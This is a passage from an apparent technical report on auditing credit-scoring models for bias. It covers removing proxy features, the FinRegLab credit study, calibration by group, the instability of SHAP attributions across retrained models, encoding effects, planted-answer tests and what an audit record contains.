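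| Change | New score | Gap in mean score | Approved, G = 1 | Approved, G = 0 | Rise in squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.2 + 0.4 × I + 0.2 × P | 0.16 | 45% | 5% | 0 |
| Drop P, retrain on I and G | 0.22 + 0.4 × I + 0.16 × G | 0.16 | 50% | 0% | 0.0036 |
| Drop P and G, retrain on I | 0.3 + 0.4 × I | 0 | 50% | 50% | 0.01 |
| Keep the model, freeze P at 0.5 | 0.3 + 0.4 × I | 0 | 50% | 50% | 0.01 |

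If the lender deletes P but keeps G, the gap in mean score stays at 0.16. The approval gap widens from 40 to 50 percentage points, because the flag had led to approval for a few people with G = 0 and rejection for a few with G = 1.

Deleting both columns closes the gap and raises the squared error by 0.01. It also makes the average score wrong for each group, which neither figure measures. People with G = 1 repay 58% of the time and people with G = 0 repay 42% of the time, but the new model gives both groups an average score of 0.50, which is 0.08 too low for the first group and 0.08 too high for the second.

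The share of applicants approved also doubles, from 25% to 50%, because every high earner now scores 0.7. To compare the models fairly, the auditor should hold the approval rate constant. Because the high earners' scores are tied, a lender who wanted to approve only a quarter of applicants would have to choose half of the high earners at random, which would approve 25% of each group.

### Retraining without sex or race

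Papanikou and colleagues retrained their random forests once without sex and once without race. The table shows the gaps before and after.

| Data | Attribute removed | Gap in favourable predictions, before | After | Gap in true positive rate, before | After | Accuracy, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | Sex | 0.165 | 0.152 | 0.093 | 0.063 | 0.82 | 0.81 |
| California | Sex | 0.108 | 0.064 | 0.040 | 0.001 | 0.81 | 0.78 |
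| Louisiana | Sex | 0.256 | 0.129 | 0.195 | 0.043 | 0.77 | 0.75 |
| Adult | Race | 0.099 | 0.102 | 0.112 | 0.016 | 0.82 | 0.81 |
| California | Race | 0.137 | 0.124 | 0.055 | 0.051 | 0.81 | 0.79 |
| Louisiana | Race | 0.261 | 0.155 | 0.207 | 0.041 | 0.77 | 0.76 |

Removing sex halved the gap in favourable predictions in Louisiana but reduced it by only 8% on Adult. A likely reason is that Adult's relationship column reveals the sex of married people. The researchers' versions of the two newer tables have no such column, and in them sex correlates mainly with occupation. On Adult, the SHAP attributions of marital status and relationship rose markedly after the removal. The attribution of race, another protected attribute, also rose slightly for women.

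On the Adult dataset, the effect of removing race depends on the measure. The gap in favourable predictions rose by 0.003, which is best read as no change because its standard error is about 0.016. The gap in true positive rates almost disappeared, while the gap in false positive rates grew from 0.025 to 0.042. The study reports only one retrained forest per attribute, so some of the smaller changes may be due to random variation in training.

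### The FinRegLab study of credit models

These experiments removed the protected attribute itself. Lenders usually exclude it from the start and consider dropping features that an attribution tool has flagged as drivers of a disparity. FinRegLab, a US nonprofit research centre, tested this practice with researchers at Stanford. Blattner, Stark and colleagues (2022) summarised the results in *Machine Learning Explainability & Fairness*, and Blattner and Spiess (2023) published the full, updated report under the same title.

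The data came from one of the three nationwide US credit bureaus. The researchers took just over 600,000 people who had applied for a credit card in 2011 or 2012, and used half for training and half for testing. The models used up to 652 features, such as past late payments and card balances, to predict serious delinquency within two years. The researchers estimated each applicant's race from name and address, and compared Black and Hispanic applicants with non-Hispanic white ones.

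The research team built a logistic regression, a boosted-tree model (XGBoost) and two neural networks. Seven technology companies applied their own diagnostic tools to these models, and the team added SHAP, LIME and permutation importance. Each response listed ten features as the main drivers of the disparity. The main fairness measure was the adverse impact ratio (AIR), the minority approval rate divided by the majority rate, so 1 means no disparity.

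Most of the tools found features connected with the disparity. To test this, the team added majority applicants to the data until a flagged feature had the same distribution in both groups, then ran the model again. For XGBoost, balancing one flagged feature this way raised the AIR by 0.12 on average, compared with 0.04 for a randomly chosen feature. When three features were balanced at once, the average increases were 0.24 for flagged features and 0.10 for random ones.

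But balancing the groups on one feature also balances everything correlated with it. In a second test, the team changed only the ten named features, in the direction that should have helped minority applicants. For XGBoost, just 4% of the responses improved the AIR at the stricter of two approval thresholds, while 68% improved the standardised mean difference (the gap in mean score divided by the spread of the scores). The named features were markers for clusters of related columns, so a model without them could still use the other columns in each cluster.

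Removing features did not work for XGBoost. Two responses recommended dropping different sets of features. Dropping one set reduced the disparity but also greatly reduced accuracy, and dropping the other reduced accuracy without reducing the disparity. A third response reweighted the training rows, which changed almost nothing.

Three automated methods did much better. They typically raised the AIR by about 10 percentage points and lowered the AUC for predicting default by about 2.5 points. At the more generous approval threshold, the three starting models approved about 56% of minority applicants and 78% of the others. The fairest alternatives raised approval rates by 10, 11 and 20 points for minority applicants and by 2, 0 and 8 points for the others. Among minority applicants, the rate of wrongful rejections fell by 6, 9 and 23 points, but the rate of approvals that ended in default rose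 by 7, 8 and 16 points.

Part of the third method's gain came from approving more people overall, which a lender could also do by moving the cut-off. Majority approvals stayed the same under the second method, so its gain cannot have come from that. The improvements also held on a second dataset with a minority share of 30% instead of about 20%.

The study's main finding has two exceptions. Dropping features sometimes improved the logistic regression, but for that model the team had let an automatic procedure choose replacement columns from the full table. One company's own model also had a much better AIR after features were dropped, and lost only a little accuracy. However, that model was less accurate than others to begin with, and its standardised mean difference did not improve.

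The result is good evidence against mechanically deleting a few top-ranked features, but weaker evidence against careful removal by someone who knows the data, because the credit bureau required the team to hide many feature names from the companies. The test covered very few removal strategies, and none of the models had been tuned for as long as a lender would tune them.

### How an automated search works

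The simplest search trains many models with different features and settings, then picks the fairest one that is accurate enough. One of the three automated methods worked this way and did not use race when building the candidates. Another, joint optimisation, puts the disparity into the training objective:

minimise: error + λ × gap

λ sets how much accuracy the lender will give up for a smaller gap. Adversarial debiasing, which the remaining method combined with joint optimisation, has a second model look for disparities in the first one's output and feeds the result back into training.

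Suppose the lender has no G column and applies joint optimisation to Model B, using squared error and the gap in mean score. With λ = 0.0625, the best weight for P is 0.1. This halves the gap to 0.08 and raises the error by 0.0025, a quarter of the increase from removing P completely. Joint optimisation can therefore find models between the two extremes of keeping P unchanged and deleting it.

The example also shows how a search can mislead. Halving the weight of P leaves applicants in the same order, so a lender who approves the top quarter would approve the same people. The penalty has to target the gap that matters. Blattner and Spiess suspect that this is why no automated method did best on every fairness measure, and why each did best on the one it had optimised.

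If the search is allowed to use G, it can close the gap with a smaller increase in error. Subtracting 0.08 from the score of everyone with G = 1 and adding 0.08 to everyone else's removes the gap in mean score and raises the error by 0.0064. But this adjustment uses the protected attribute directly, which a flip test would reveal.

Lenders disagree about how far a search for a fairer model may go. *The Fair Lending Model* (Black, Bogen and colleagues, 2026) reports 35 interviews with people who work on US fair lending. Some described building thousands of candidate models and choosing the fairest within 1–2% of the best performance. One institution gave its developers a tool that estimates a model's bias without revealing anyone's race, but limited how often they could run it because it feared that repeated runs would amount to using race. Many firms avoid using any protected data during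 development because they believe the law forbids it, a reading that Black and colleagues dispute.

### Later evidence on removal

Practitioners mostly agree with the FinRegLab result. In interviews by Black and colleagues, the main remedy they described was still dropping one feature at a time and retraining, but most who discussed it thought complex models needed newer methods, and one called it "an old school method". Their views come from experience with the method, but the interviews didn't measure how well it works.

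Atif and Giudici (2026), in *A Rank Graduation metric for Algorithmic fairness*, tested feature removal on US mortgage data with four types of model, none of which received race as an input. They measured whether prediction errors fell more heavily on one group, rather than who gets approved. All four models showed this disparity, and the removal results indicated that no single predictor was responsible. They conclude that the disparity comes from differences between the groups throughout the lending data.

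Hurlin, Pérignon and Saurin (2022) report a more hopeful result in *The Fairness of Credit Scoring Models*. They identified variables behind a gender disparity in data on retail borrowers, then froze one of them without retraining the model. This could be enough to pass their fairness tests with little loss of accuracy, and it worked better than methods that re-estimate the model.

The last row of the Model B table shows why. When the lender freezes P at 0.5, the gap closes even if G is in the table, because the existing model never learned to use G. Only retraining lets the model learn a substitute for P. Freezing P at 0 would also close the gap, but it would make every score with P = 1 too low by 0.2 and raise the error by 0.02 instead of 0.01.

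Freezing also has limits. Model D splits the postcode flag's weight between two copies, so freezing one closes only half the gap. In Hurlin and colleagues' study, a model passes if a statistical test detects no difference, which can happen because either the difference or the sample is small. The frozen model also needs another check whenever the owner retrains it, because the new version may use other columns.

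### When direct use is unlawful

Removing a feature can be right regardless of how it affects the gap. US fair lending law forbids lenders from basing decisions on race or sex, so a lender that uses Model A must remove G. Two applicants who differ only in G then get the same score, which is worthwhile even if the groups' average scores still differ.

Lenders sometimes go further and exclude features that correlate so strongly with a protected attribute that a regulator might see them as a pretext for discrimination, according to FinRegLab's *Explainability & Fairness in Machine Learning for Credit Underwriting* (2023). A former regulator told Black and colleagues that institutions keep red, yellow and green lists of variables, barring red ones from models and requiring further analysis of yellow ones.

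Removing the attribute may reduce its effect without eliminating it. If repayment follows Model A's scores and the lender retrains on income and P, the gap falls only from 0.20 to 0.128. *Debiasing Alternative Data for Credit Underwriting Using Causal Inference* (2024) compares two ways of dealing with the remaining effect. The first drops race and every feature whose correlation with being Black is stronger than 0.05, which removes 89 of 1,012 features. The second trains a model on every feature, including race, and then scores every applicant as white.

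On the loan data, the second method trains a model on G, P and income. The model gives P no weight because G already explains the difference in repayment, and scoring everyone as if G = 1 reduces the gap to zero. If repayment follows Model B instead, P keeps its full weight and the gap stays at 0.16. The method therefore removes a column's influence as a stand-in for the group and keeps what the column predicts on its own. But it uses the protected attribute in training, which many US lenders will not risk.

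The legal position on indirect effects is less settled. Black and colleagues note that the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau has removed liability for disparate impact from the regulation implementing the Equal Credit Opportunity Act. But courts have consistently found that the act itself still prohibits disparate impact.

### When the attribute corrects the predictions

Leaving out a protected attribute can miscalibrate a model, so that its predicted risks are too high for one group and too low for another, as in the Model B example with both columns removed. *Algorithmic Bias in Lending* (Coots, Bartlett and colleagues, 2025) found this in an audit of a large US online lending platform.

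The study covered 79,251 three-year personal loans from 2019, all of which a lending platform had approved and priced automatically without using race or gender. If the platform had priced risk accurately, loans to each group should have been about equally profitable. Loans to Black borrowers returned 7.7% a year, compared with 8.3% to 8.8% for white, Hispanic and Asian borrowers. Loans to men returned 8.3% and loans to women 9.1%. Relative to their actual risk, Black borrowers and men paid too little and women paid too much.

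The platform withheld its risk score, so Coots and colleagues trained their own model on the same features. Their model underestimated the default risk of Black borrowers and overestimated that of women. A second model that also received estimated race and gender was calibrated for every group. Its AUC was 0.667, compared with 0.665 for the first, so an auditor who looked only at AUC would have called race and gender redundant.

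The reconstruction may differ from the platform's own model, but the loan records support the same conclusion. Among borrowers who paid the same interest rate, Black borrowers defaulted more often than white borrowers, and women less often than men. The lender also aimed for higher returns from riskier borrowers, which should have made loans to Black borrowers and men slightly more profitable, not less. The main weaknesses are that the platform inferred race and gender from names and addresses, and that the profit test covers only prices, so it cannot detect unfair refusals.

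Whether the correction is fairer depends on the measure of fairness. Using both attributes would raise approvals for women by 1.5 percentage points and lower them for men by 0.5 points. It would also lower approvals for Black applicants by 3 points and raise their average interest rate by 0.8 points. Keeping an attribute to improve calibration can therefore make prices more accurate but harm the group that a bias audit is usually meant to protect.

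Coots and colleagues say that a US lender could not legally use the second model. The lender could look for other features that explain the remaining difference in risk, but nobody knows which ones would. The lesson for auditors is to check calibration within each group before and after removing any column, even one that is not itself protected.

### A before-and-after protocol

1. Write down the reason for the removal: unlawful direct use, a suspected proxy, or a large share of the gap. Choose the gap measure, the smallest improvement worth having and the largest acceptable loss of accuracy before seeing any results.
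2. Set aside two samples with known outcomes and groups, one for choosing between models and one for the final check. Keep the protected attribute for these tests even if the model may not use it.
3. Retrain the full model with several random seeds, as a baseline for changes in the gap and the error.
4. Record the gap, the error, the calibration in each group and every feature's attribution.
5. Build the alternatives: freeze the flagged column, drop it and retrain, drop it together with its likely substitutes, and search more widely if the law and the budget allow.
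6. Compare all the models on the first sample at the same approval rate. Resample the applicants many times to get a confidence interval for each change in the gap.
7. List the features whose attribution rose, and repeat the flip test and the proxy tests on the new model.
8. Count the people in each group who gained or lost an approval.
9. Run the chosen model once on the second sample. The fairest of a thousand candidates will look better than it is on the data used to choose it.

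If the lender removed the feature because using it directly is unlawful, a flip test on the new model shows whether the removal worked, and the other steps measure the side effects. If the lender removed it for either of the other two reasons, the lender should put it back unless the gap has fallen by more than it varies between random seeds.

People argue most about how much accuracy to give up in step 1. Some of Black and colleagues' interviewees worked with firms that accepted no loss, and one said that modellers would treat a change of 0.000001 in AUC as meaningful. Another pointed out that lenders let models deteriorate by 2.5% or 5% before retraining them. That tolerance is a reasonable starting point because the lender already accepts it for business reasons.

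## Checking that the scores hold up and recording how they were made

Comparing attribution scores before and after a change to a model only works if the auditor knows how much the scores vary when nothing important has changed. They can vary because the software sampled different rows, the owner retrained the model, or someone stored a column differently. The auditor can measure each effect separately, and she can also test her method on a model whose workings she already knows.

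### New samples and new seeds

The check that needs the least computation keeps the model fixed and repeats only the random parts of the calculation. The auditor computes the scores about 20 times, each time with a new background sample and a new random seed. She then uses the standard deviation of each score to judge how many of its digits are reliable.

In Model B, the SHAP value of the postcode flag P for an applicant with P = 1 is 0.2 times the share of background rows with P = 0. The true value is 0.10. The estimate has a standard error of 0.01 with 100 random background rows and 0.003 with 1,000. Both errors are too small to change the finding that income, at 0.20, counts for more. But with 100 rows, the auditor shouldn't treat a difference of 0.01 between two features as meaningful.

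Retraining can matter far more than sampling. Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *The Attribution Impossibility*, compared the two on a breast cancer dataset with 30 features (435 pairs). They counted a pair as unstable if its two SHAP scores swapped order more than 10% of the time.

| What changed between runs | Unstable pairs |
|---|---|
| Background sample of 200 rows, same neural network | 18 (4%) |
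| Background sample of 50 rows, same neural network | 47 (11%) |
| The neural network itself, trained 20 times | 380 (87%) |

The auditor should explain the same rows every time. In an experiment with boosted trees, Caraker and colleagues found 162 unstable pairs when each model had its own test rows and 102 when all models shared one test set.

### Retraining the model

To check for retraining effects, the owner trains the model again with the same settings and a new seed. XGBoost produces the same model for every seed unless it is set to sample rows or columns at random. Without that sampling, the owner has to vary the training data instead. When Caraker and colleagues kept the seed fixed and trained 50 models on different random selections of 80% of the rows, 45 pairs of features were still unstable.

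Some of this instability is unavoidable when features are collinear, meaning strongly correlated. Caraker and colleagues prove that no ranking of collinear features can have all three of these properties:

- Faithful: if one feature has a higher score than another in a model, it ranks higher.
- Stable: the ranking is the same for every retrained model.
- Complete: the ranking puts every pair of features in order, with no ties.

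The proof is short enough to give in full. Suppose the lender's table holds P and an exact copy, P′. Two training runs could produce these models, which give every real applicant the same score:

Run 1: score = 0.2 + 0.4 × I + 0.2 × P

Run 2: score = 0.2 + 0.4 × I + 0.2 × P′

1. In run 1, P has a mean absolute SHAP value of 0.10 and P′ has 0. In run 2, the values are the other way round.
2. A complete ranking has to put one of them higher. Suppose it is P.
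3. A stable ranking then puts P higher for run 2 as well.
4. A faithful ranking has to put P′ higher for run 2, which is a contradiction. Starting with P′ in step 2 leads to the same contradiction with run 1.

The argument applies to any attribution method and any type of model, as long as two models from the same training process rank a pair of features in opposite orders. Caraker and colleagues verified it in Lean, a program that checks proofs.

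Correlated features produce such models only if they are also about equally important. In the breast cancer data, two measures of cell size with a correlation of 0.98 and similar scores changed places in 48% of comparisons. In data on 32,581 LendingClub loans, the borrower's age and length of credit history had a correlation of 0.86, but age was about three times as important and the order never changed.

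### How common the instability is

Caraker and colleagues surveyed 77 public datasets. They trained 20 boosted-tree models on each, with different seeds, and looked at every pair of features with a correlation above 0.5. They counted a dataset as unstable if, for at least one such pair, the two features ranked in the less common order in more than 10% of the models. By this measure, 52 datasets (68%) were unstable, with a 95% confidence interval of 56% to 77%. The rate was 35% for datasets with fewer than 20 features and 93% for those with 20 or more.

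The paper calls 68% conservative because 20 models are too few to detect many unstable pairs. It puts the chance of detecting such a pair at 32% in one place and about 60% in another. These figures match true rates of 10% and 15%, respectively.

But the survey could also have counted too many datasets. By the paper's calculation, a pair with a true rate of 5% has a 7.5% chance of crossing the threshold. A wide table can have hundreds of correlated pairs, and the dataset is counted if even one of them crosses. This probably explains part of the difference between small and large datasets. The unstable pair may also consist of two features that hardly matter. According to the paper's introduction, the "most important feature" changes in 68% of the datasets, but the survey did not measure that.

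The survey gives auditors a good reason to check for instability in any table with more than a few columns, but it doesn't show how often a top-ranked feature would drop in the ranking.

### Averaging over retrained models

DASH, the remedy Caraker and colleagues propose, gives up completeness. The owner leaves the deployed model unchanged, trains many models with different seeds, computes each feature's mean absolute SHAP value in each one, and averages the results. In the example with P and P′, each feature averages 0.05, so they tie.

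The number of models needed depends on how close the two features are. For a 5% chance that the average puts a pair in the wrong order, the formula is:

models needed = 2.71 × (standard deviation of the difference / mean difference)²

If one feature's score is higher than another's by 0.02 on average, with a standard deviation of 0.05, the owner needs to average 17 models. On simulated data, averaging 25 models brought the flip rate below 1%. But for the two measures of cell size, the order still flipped 29.8% of the time with 25 models, and by the formula they need about 120. The flip rate fell to zero with 50 models, but this is weak evidence because the researchers had trained only 50, so every average of 50 would use the same models.

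Caraker and colleagues report two features as tied if their mean difference divided by its standard error is below 1.96. They suggest training five models as a first check, but a stricter threshold of about 2.8 is appropriate in that case because five values give a poor estimate of the standard deviation. Even when a pair passes, individual models can disagree on the order. In the example above, 25 models give a ratio of 0.02 / (0.05 / 5) = 2, which passes, so the average order is fairly certain. But if the differences follow a bell curve, about 34% of the individual models have the opposite order.

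### What the impossibility result leaves intact

The theorem concerns rankings across retrained models and does not show that a score is wrong for the model the auditor is examining. In run 1, the lender's model uses P and ignores P′, so SHAP correctly gives P′ a score of zero. The average of 0.05 would be wrong for both runs, because neither model gives the two copies equal weight. An auditor who wants to know what the deployed model does should use that model's scores, not the average.

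The difference matters to applicants too. Caraker and colleagues simulated 10,000 loan applications with five correlated types of income, such as salary and bonus, and trained 25 models. For 43.2% of the 6,602 refused applicants, the top reason for refusal depended on which model the researchers used. Averaging across the models gave each applicant a single stable reason. But each refusal is based on one model's output, and the top reason in the average may have played no part in that output.

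Caraker and colleagues also describe single-model fairness audits as a "coin flip". This is true when an auditor concludes that a model relies on a proxy because the proxy outranks a correlated, equally important feature. An auditor can avoid this problem by checking whether a column predicts the protected attribute and whether changing it moves this model's score. These checks would correctly identify P as the proxy in run 1 and P′ in run 2.

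Averaging is useful for claims about the lender's process, such as "models trained on this table rely on postcode". These claims are also safer when they cover a group of columns. The combined SHAP value of P and P′ is 0.10 in both runs, and together they account for the entire 0.16 gap between groups. Retraining may invalidate an auditor's report that names P as the source, but it will not invalidate one that names postcode.

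### Changing the encoding

Before training a model, its owner decides how to represent each input. Age can be a number or a set of bands, and race can have eight categories or two. These choices affect attribution scores even when nobody intends them to.

Hwang, Bell and colleagues (2025), in *SHAP-based Explanations are Sensitive to Feature Representation*, tested how grouping age into bands changes its SHAP ranking. They used census data for 46,144 people in Virginia to predict whether income exceeded $50,000. They grouped age into bands of equal width or bands with equal numbers of people, trained a new boosted-tree model for each version and ranked each person's features by SHAP value. With five or ten bands, age moved by as much as 20 places for some people. Where age had ranked first, it often fell three to five places. On average, age became more important as the number of bands increased.

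A move of 20 places is possible in a dataset with eight features because each category of a feature such as occupation or education has its own yes/no column, and each column is ranked separately.

For race, Hwang and colleagues kept one category and merged the rest, again with a new model each time. The average SHAP value of race fell in every version. Separating only white people from everyone else lowered the average slightly but greatly reduced the share of people for whom race was the top feature. Separating only Asian people clearly lowered both figures. But for the few people whose top feature was still race, its average SHAP value was higher than with the original categories.

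A small example shows why merging lowers the score. Suppose ethnicity is independent of the other columns, half of applicants belong to ethnic group X, a quarter to Y and a quarter to Z, and the model subtracts 0.2 from the score of everyone in Z.

| Categories in the table | What the retrained model takes off | Mean absolute SHAP of ethnicity |
|---|---|---|
| X, Y, Z | 0.2 from Z | 0.075 |
| X, and Y with Z | 0.1 from Y and Z | 0.050 |
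| Y, and X with Z | 0.067 from X and Z | 0.025 |

Each score is correct for its own model. Merging Y with Z halves the penalty for Z and creates one for Y. Similarly, Hwang and colleagues retrained the model for each encoding, so some of the change in importance reflects a real change in what the model does. Their experiments are evidence that encoding matters, but not that SHAP's scores were wrong.

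The number of columns that store a fact can change its attribution scores without changing the model's behaviour. Suppose the lender stores income in two columns, "high income" and "low income", and the model adds 0.2 for the first and subtracts 0.2 for the second. Every applicant gets the same output as in Model B, but each income column now has a mean absolute SHAP value of 0.10, so income appears no more important than P. The auditor can correct this by summing each person's SHAP values across the columns that store the same fact before taking absolute values, as Hwang and colleagues did for race.

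To check how the encoding affects the scores, the auditor asks the model's owner to retrain with two or three reasonable alternative encodings, then compares the change in each score with the change from a new seed. She should measure the group gap using the most detailed categories available, whichever ones the model receives. In the example, an auditor who recorded only "X" and "not X" could not see that the original model penalised only Z.

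### Planting a known answer

Repeating a calculation shows whether a score is consistent, but a method can make the same mistake every time. To test accuracy, the auditor needs a case where she knows the correct score. For example, she can type in Model B, run an attribution tool on it and check whether G gets a score of zero.

A more realistic version uses the owner's own data and software:

1. Take the real columns, so that their correlations stay realistic.
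2. Generate a new outcome from a formula that gives the protected attribute, or a suspected proxy, a known weight.
3. Train a model on this outcome with the owner's usual settings.
4. Run the flip test or the freeze test to confirm that the trained model uses the planted feature.
5. Compute the attribution scores and see whether they reveal it.
6. Repeat with smaller weights, and with a weight of zero to count false alarms.

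The sixth step is needed to interpret a clean result. If the method finds a planted weight of 0.05 but misses one of 0.01, finding nothing in the real model doesn't rule out an effect of 0.01.

*AGOP-IxG* (Katakam, 2026) compared five attribution methods on neural networks, using three artificial tasks in which the features that affected the outcome were known in advance. Each task had 5,000 rows, three possible outcomes and 20 features, of which only five or six affected the outcome. One task was linear, one used curves such as sines and squares, and one depended on products of features.

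AGOP-IxG, the method that the paper proposes, starts from the gradient, which is the slope of the model's score with respect to each feature. It averages the products of these slopes over the training rows to get a matrix M of the directions in which the score usually varies, and drops the weak directions as noise. The attribution of feature j is then:

attribution(j) = (value of j − average of j) × (gradient × M)(j)

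The table gives two measures, averaged over four seeds. The rank correlation compares each method's ordering of the features with the planted one, where 1 is a perfect match. The noise share is the proportion of the attribution that went to features with no effect on the outcome.

| Method | Rank correlation: linear | Curved | Products | Noise share: linear | Curved | Products |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
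| AGOP-IxG | 0.71 | 0.52 | 0.53 | 0.07 | 0.24 | 0.40 |
| SHAP | 0.64 | 0.51 | 0.47 | 0.16 | 0.41 | 0.50 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.56 | 0.40 | 0.43 | 0.25 | 0.45 | 0.53 |
| Input × gradient | 0.52 | 0.40 | 0.43 | 0.30 | 0.46 | 0.54 |
| LIME | 0.70 | 0.36 | 0.23 | 0.17 | 0.62 | 0.63 |

A method that spread its attribution evenly across features would have a noise share of 0.75 on the first two tasks and 0.70 on the third. On the task with products, LIME was only a little better than this baseline, and SHAP gave half of its attribution to irrelevant features. LIME did well on the linear task, as expected of a method that fits a linear model.

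These results are weaker evidence against SHAP than they look, because the planted answer describes the formula that generated the data, not the trained network. The networks fitted their training rows perfectly, including random errors in the labels, but were right on only about 85% of new rows in the two harder tasks. A network that has memorised errors may use the irrelevant features, and a faithful score should then reflect that use. Step 4 of the procedure guards against confusing the formula with the network. On the two harder tasks, the benchmark also defined the right answer as a feature's value times its slope, which resembles AGOP-IxG more than SHAP.

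The benchmark doesn't show which method to use in a typical audit either. AGOP-IxG needs a useful gradient, which a decision tree lacks because its output changes in steps. Testing against a planted answer also works for trees.

### What removal curves can show

Real data have no planted answer, so researchers often test an attribution method by removing features in the order it gives them. If the order is good, the prediction should change quickly. The area over the perturbation curve (AOPC), a measure first used on images, averages these changes:

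AOPC = [Σ (score of the original row − score after removing the top k features)] / (K + 1), summed over k = 0 to K

For an applicant to Model B with a high income, P = 1 and G = 1, SHAP ranks income first, then P, then G. Removing the features in that order, by setting each to its average of 0.5, lowers the score from 0.8 to 0.6, then to 0.5, where it stays. Counting the starting point, the total drops are 0, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.3, which average to an AOPC of 0.20. The reverse order gives 0.10, and random orders average 0.15. A method that scores no better than random does not identify the features that move this prediction.

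A good AOPC is less informative. It depends only on the order in which the scores rank the features, so a method that gave income 0.20 and P 0.001 would do as well as SHAP. It also depends on how the test removes features. Setting them to their averages favours marginal SHAP, as in the LendingClub comparison described earlier, and can create combinations of values that no real person could have. If the model can use a second copy of a column, removing the first may not change its output.

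AOPC also doesn't measure bias. The order with the best AOPC for Model B starts with income, which adds nothing to the group gap. An auditor can draw a more relevant curve by freezing columns in order of their share of the gap and recording the gap that remains after each one. In Model B, freezing P alone reduces the gap from 0.16 to 0.

Some researchers retrain the model each time they remove features, to avoid running it on unrealistic rows. Katakam did this for the same five methods on the Adult census data and on a table of 30,000 credit card customers, removing between 5% and 50% of the features. The areas under the accuracy curves (lower is better) ranged from 0.394 to 0.401 on Adult and from 0.374 to 0.383 on the credit data. These differences are too small to be a basis for choosing a method. AGOP-IxG, which had the best rank correlations in the planted tests, came last on Adult.

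Retraining also changes what the curves measure, as it does with the drop-and-retrain score. Correctly ranking P above P′ for run 1 would not improve a method's result, because a retrained model could use P′ instead. Curves with retraining are therefore better for finding replaceable columns than for checking a description of the existing model.

### Small groups

Attribution scores might be less accurate for small groups, but there is little direct evidence. Popoola and Sheppard state that explanation quality is systematically lower for demographic minorities. They cite work by Begley and colleagues, but it is weak support because it is mainly about how much each feature contributes to a gap between groups.

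A small group has little influence on a global average, which is still one good statistical reason for caution. In Model A, G moves every score by 0.2, and its mean absolute SHAP value is 0.10 when the groups are equal in size. If only 4% of applicants had G = 0, the same penalty would give G a mean absolute SHAP value of about 0.015, which an auditor could easily overlook in a list of features.

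A small background sample makes this worse. If a group makes up 4% of applicants, a sample of 50 random rows has a 13% chance of containing none of its members. Marginal SHAP would then compare majority applicants only with people who have the same value of G, so G would get a score of zero for every majority applicant. The auditor can prevent this by using a larger sample, or by sampling each group separately and weighting the rows to match the population.

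Averages within a small group are also noisy. Among people with G = 1 in Model B, the SHAP value of P has a standard deviation of 0.06, so the standard error of its mean is 0.002 for 1,000 people but 0.012 for 25. Finally, the model is trained on few rows from a small group, so its behaviour on that group may vary more from one training run to the next.

The auditor can test for all of this by reporting each check separately for each group. She compares how much the scores vary between repeats, how often retraining changes a person's top feature, and how well the method finds a planted effect that applies only to the small group. The flip test still works when a group is too small for a useful average, because it needs only one person at a time.

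### Whether a better benchmark score helps people

A score can pass these tests and still not be useful to the person who reads it. The human study by Oliveira e Silva and colleagues directly tested the link between passing and usefulness. Participants saw the model's risk score for each case, usually explained by a chart of the four features with the largest SHAP values. They decided whether the case was risky, rated their confidence, and said whether the explanation was clear or confusing. Only five of them were professional fraud analysts. The chart's layout stayed the same, but the version of SHAP used to produce it varied at random.

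The removal score in the table measures how quickly the model becomes uncertain as features are removed in order of importance. Lower is better. The clarity column compares the odds of a "clear" rating with the average over all versions. The confidence column compares the odds of higher confidence with those for cases without an explanation. In both columns, a value of 1 means no difference.

| How SHAP fills in hidden features | Removal score | Clarity | Confidence |
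|---|---|---|---|
| Zeros | 0.11 | 0.57 | 1.20 |
| Averages | 0.19 | 1.17 | 1.49 |
| Any value in the range, equally likely | 0.15 | 0.79 | 1.02 |
| Real rows (marginal) | 0.16 | 1.18 | 1.11 |
| Each feature drawn separately | 0.16 | 1.52 | 1.20 |
| Values typical of similar people (conditional) | 0.16 | 1.23 | 1.58 |
| Altered rows that reach a chosen outcome | 0.20 | 1.25 | 1.55 |
| Real rows with scores in a chosen range | 0.18 | 0.68 | 1.30 |

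People found the version with the best removal score the most confusing. When Oliveira e Silva and colleagues looked at individual cases, none of the standard quality measures was associated with greater clarity or confidence. Explanations that concentrated on a few features, which researchers often assume are easier to understand, were associated with lower confidence.

The quality measures are still useful, because a removal curve tests whether a score describes the model, and an accurate description need not be easy to read. The rise in confidence without a gain in accuracy is more worrying, although the estimates for accuracy were imprecise. With an explanation, the odds of a correct decision were between 0.76 and 1.19 times the odds without one, with standard errors of around 0.2, so the study could have missed a moderate benefit or harm. Participants were also looking for risky cases,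 so the study didn't test whether SHAP charts help people notice bias.

Auditors should print the uncertainty in the scores and any failed checks next to the chart, where an overconfident reader will see them.

### The audit record

An auditor should record enough detail for someone else to compute the same scores. Sarpong and Commey argue that every attribution method relies on assumptions, and that researchers should report them with the result. They cite a comparison of six methods in which the median rank correlation between two explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5. The auditor therefore needs to write more than "we used feature attribution."

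Five choices can define a score. Three matter for the methods in this report: what it means for a feature to be absent, what the method compares each person with, and which altered rows count as nearby. The other two, a path between two rows and a rule for passing credit back through a network, apply mainly to neural networks.

The table shows a record for an imagined audit of Model B.

| Item | Example entry |
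|---|---|
| Model | Version and date of the deployed model; scores before any cut-off |
| Score | Marginal SHAP by KernelSHAP, all subsets; software version |
| Background data | 1,000 random applicants from the past year; file saved |
| Encoding | G, P and income as one yes/no column each; income split at the median |
| Sample size | 1,000 explained rows from each group |
| Seeds | 1 to 20 for sampling; 101 to 120 for retraining |
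| Result | P carries 0.16 of the 0.16 gap, with a 95% interval of 0.155 to 0.165 |
| New samples | SHAP value of P for an applicant with P = 1: 0.10, standard deviation 0.003 |
| Retraining | P scored higher than G in all 20 models |
| Other encodings | With income in ten bands, P's share of the gap stayed at 0.16 |
| Planted answer | Found a weight of 0.05 on G; missed a weight of 0.01 |
| Direct test | Flipping G changed no scores |

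The auditor should save the actual background rows and explained rows, because a description such as "a random sample" is not enough to reproduce the scores. She should also keep the results of failed checks. If P and another column had swapped ranks in 6 of the 20 retrained models, she would need to record that and name the two columns together in the report.

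## Auditing a model that someone else controls

An auditor can fill in a record like this one only if she can choose the rows, run the model and retrain it. Outside auditors can rarely do all three, because owners treat their models as trade secrets and privacy law protects the people in the data. The access the owner grants determines which questions she can answer and how much she has to rely on the owner's claims.

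### What each level of access allows

| What the auditor has | What she can find out | What she cannot find out |
|---|---|---|
| Decisions and explanations for a sample of people | The gap in decisions, if she knows each person's group | Whether the model uses the protected attribute, unless she trusts the explanations |
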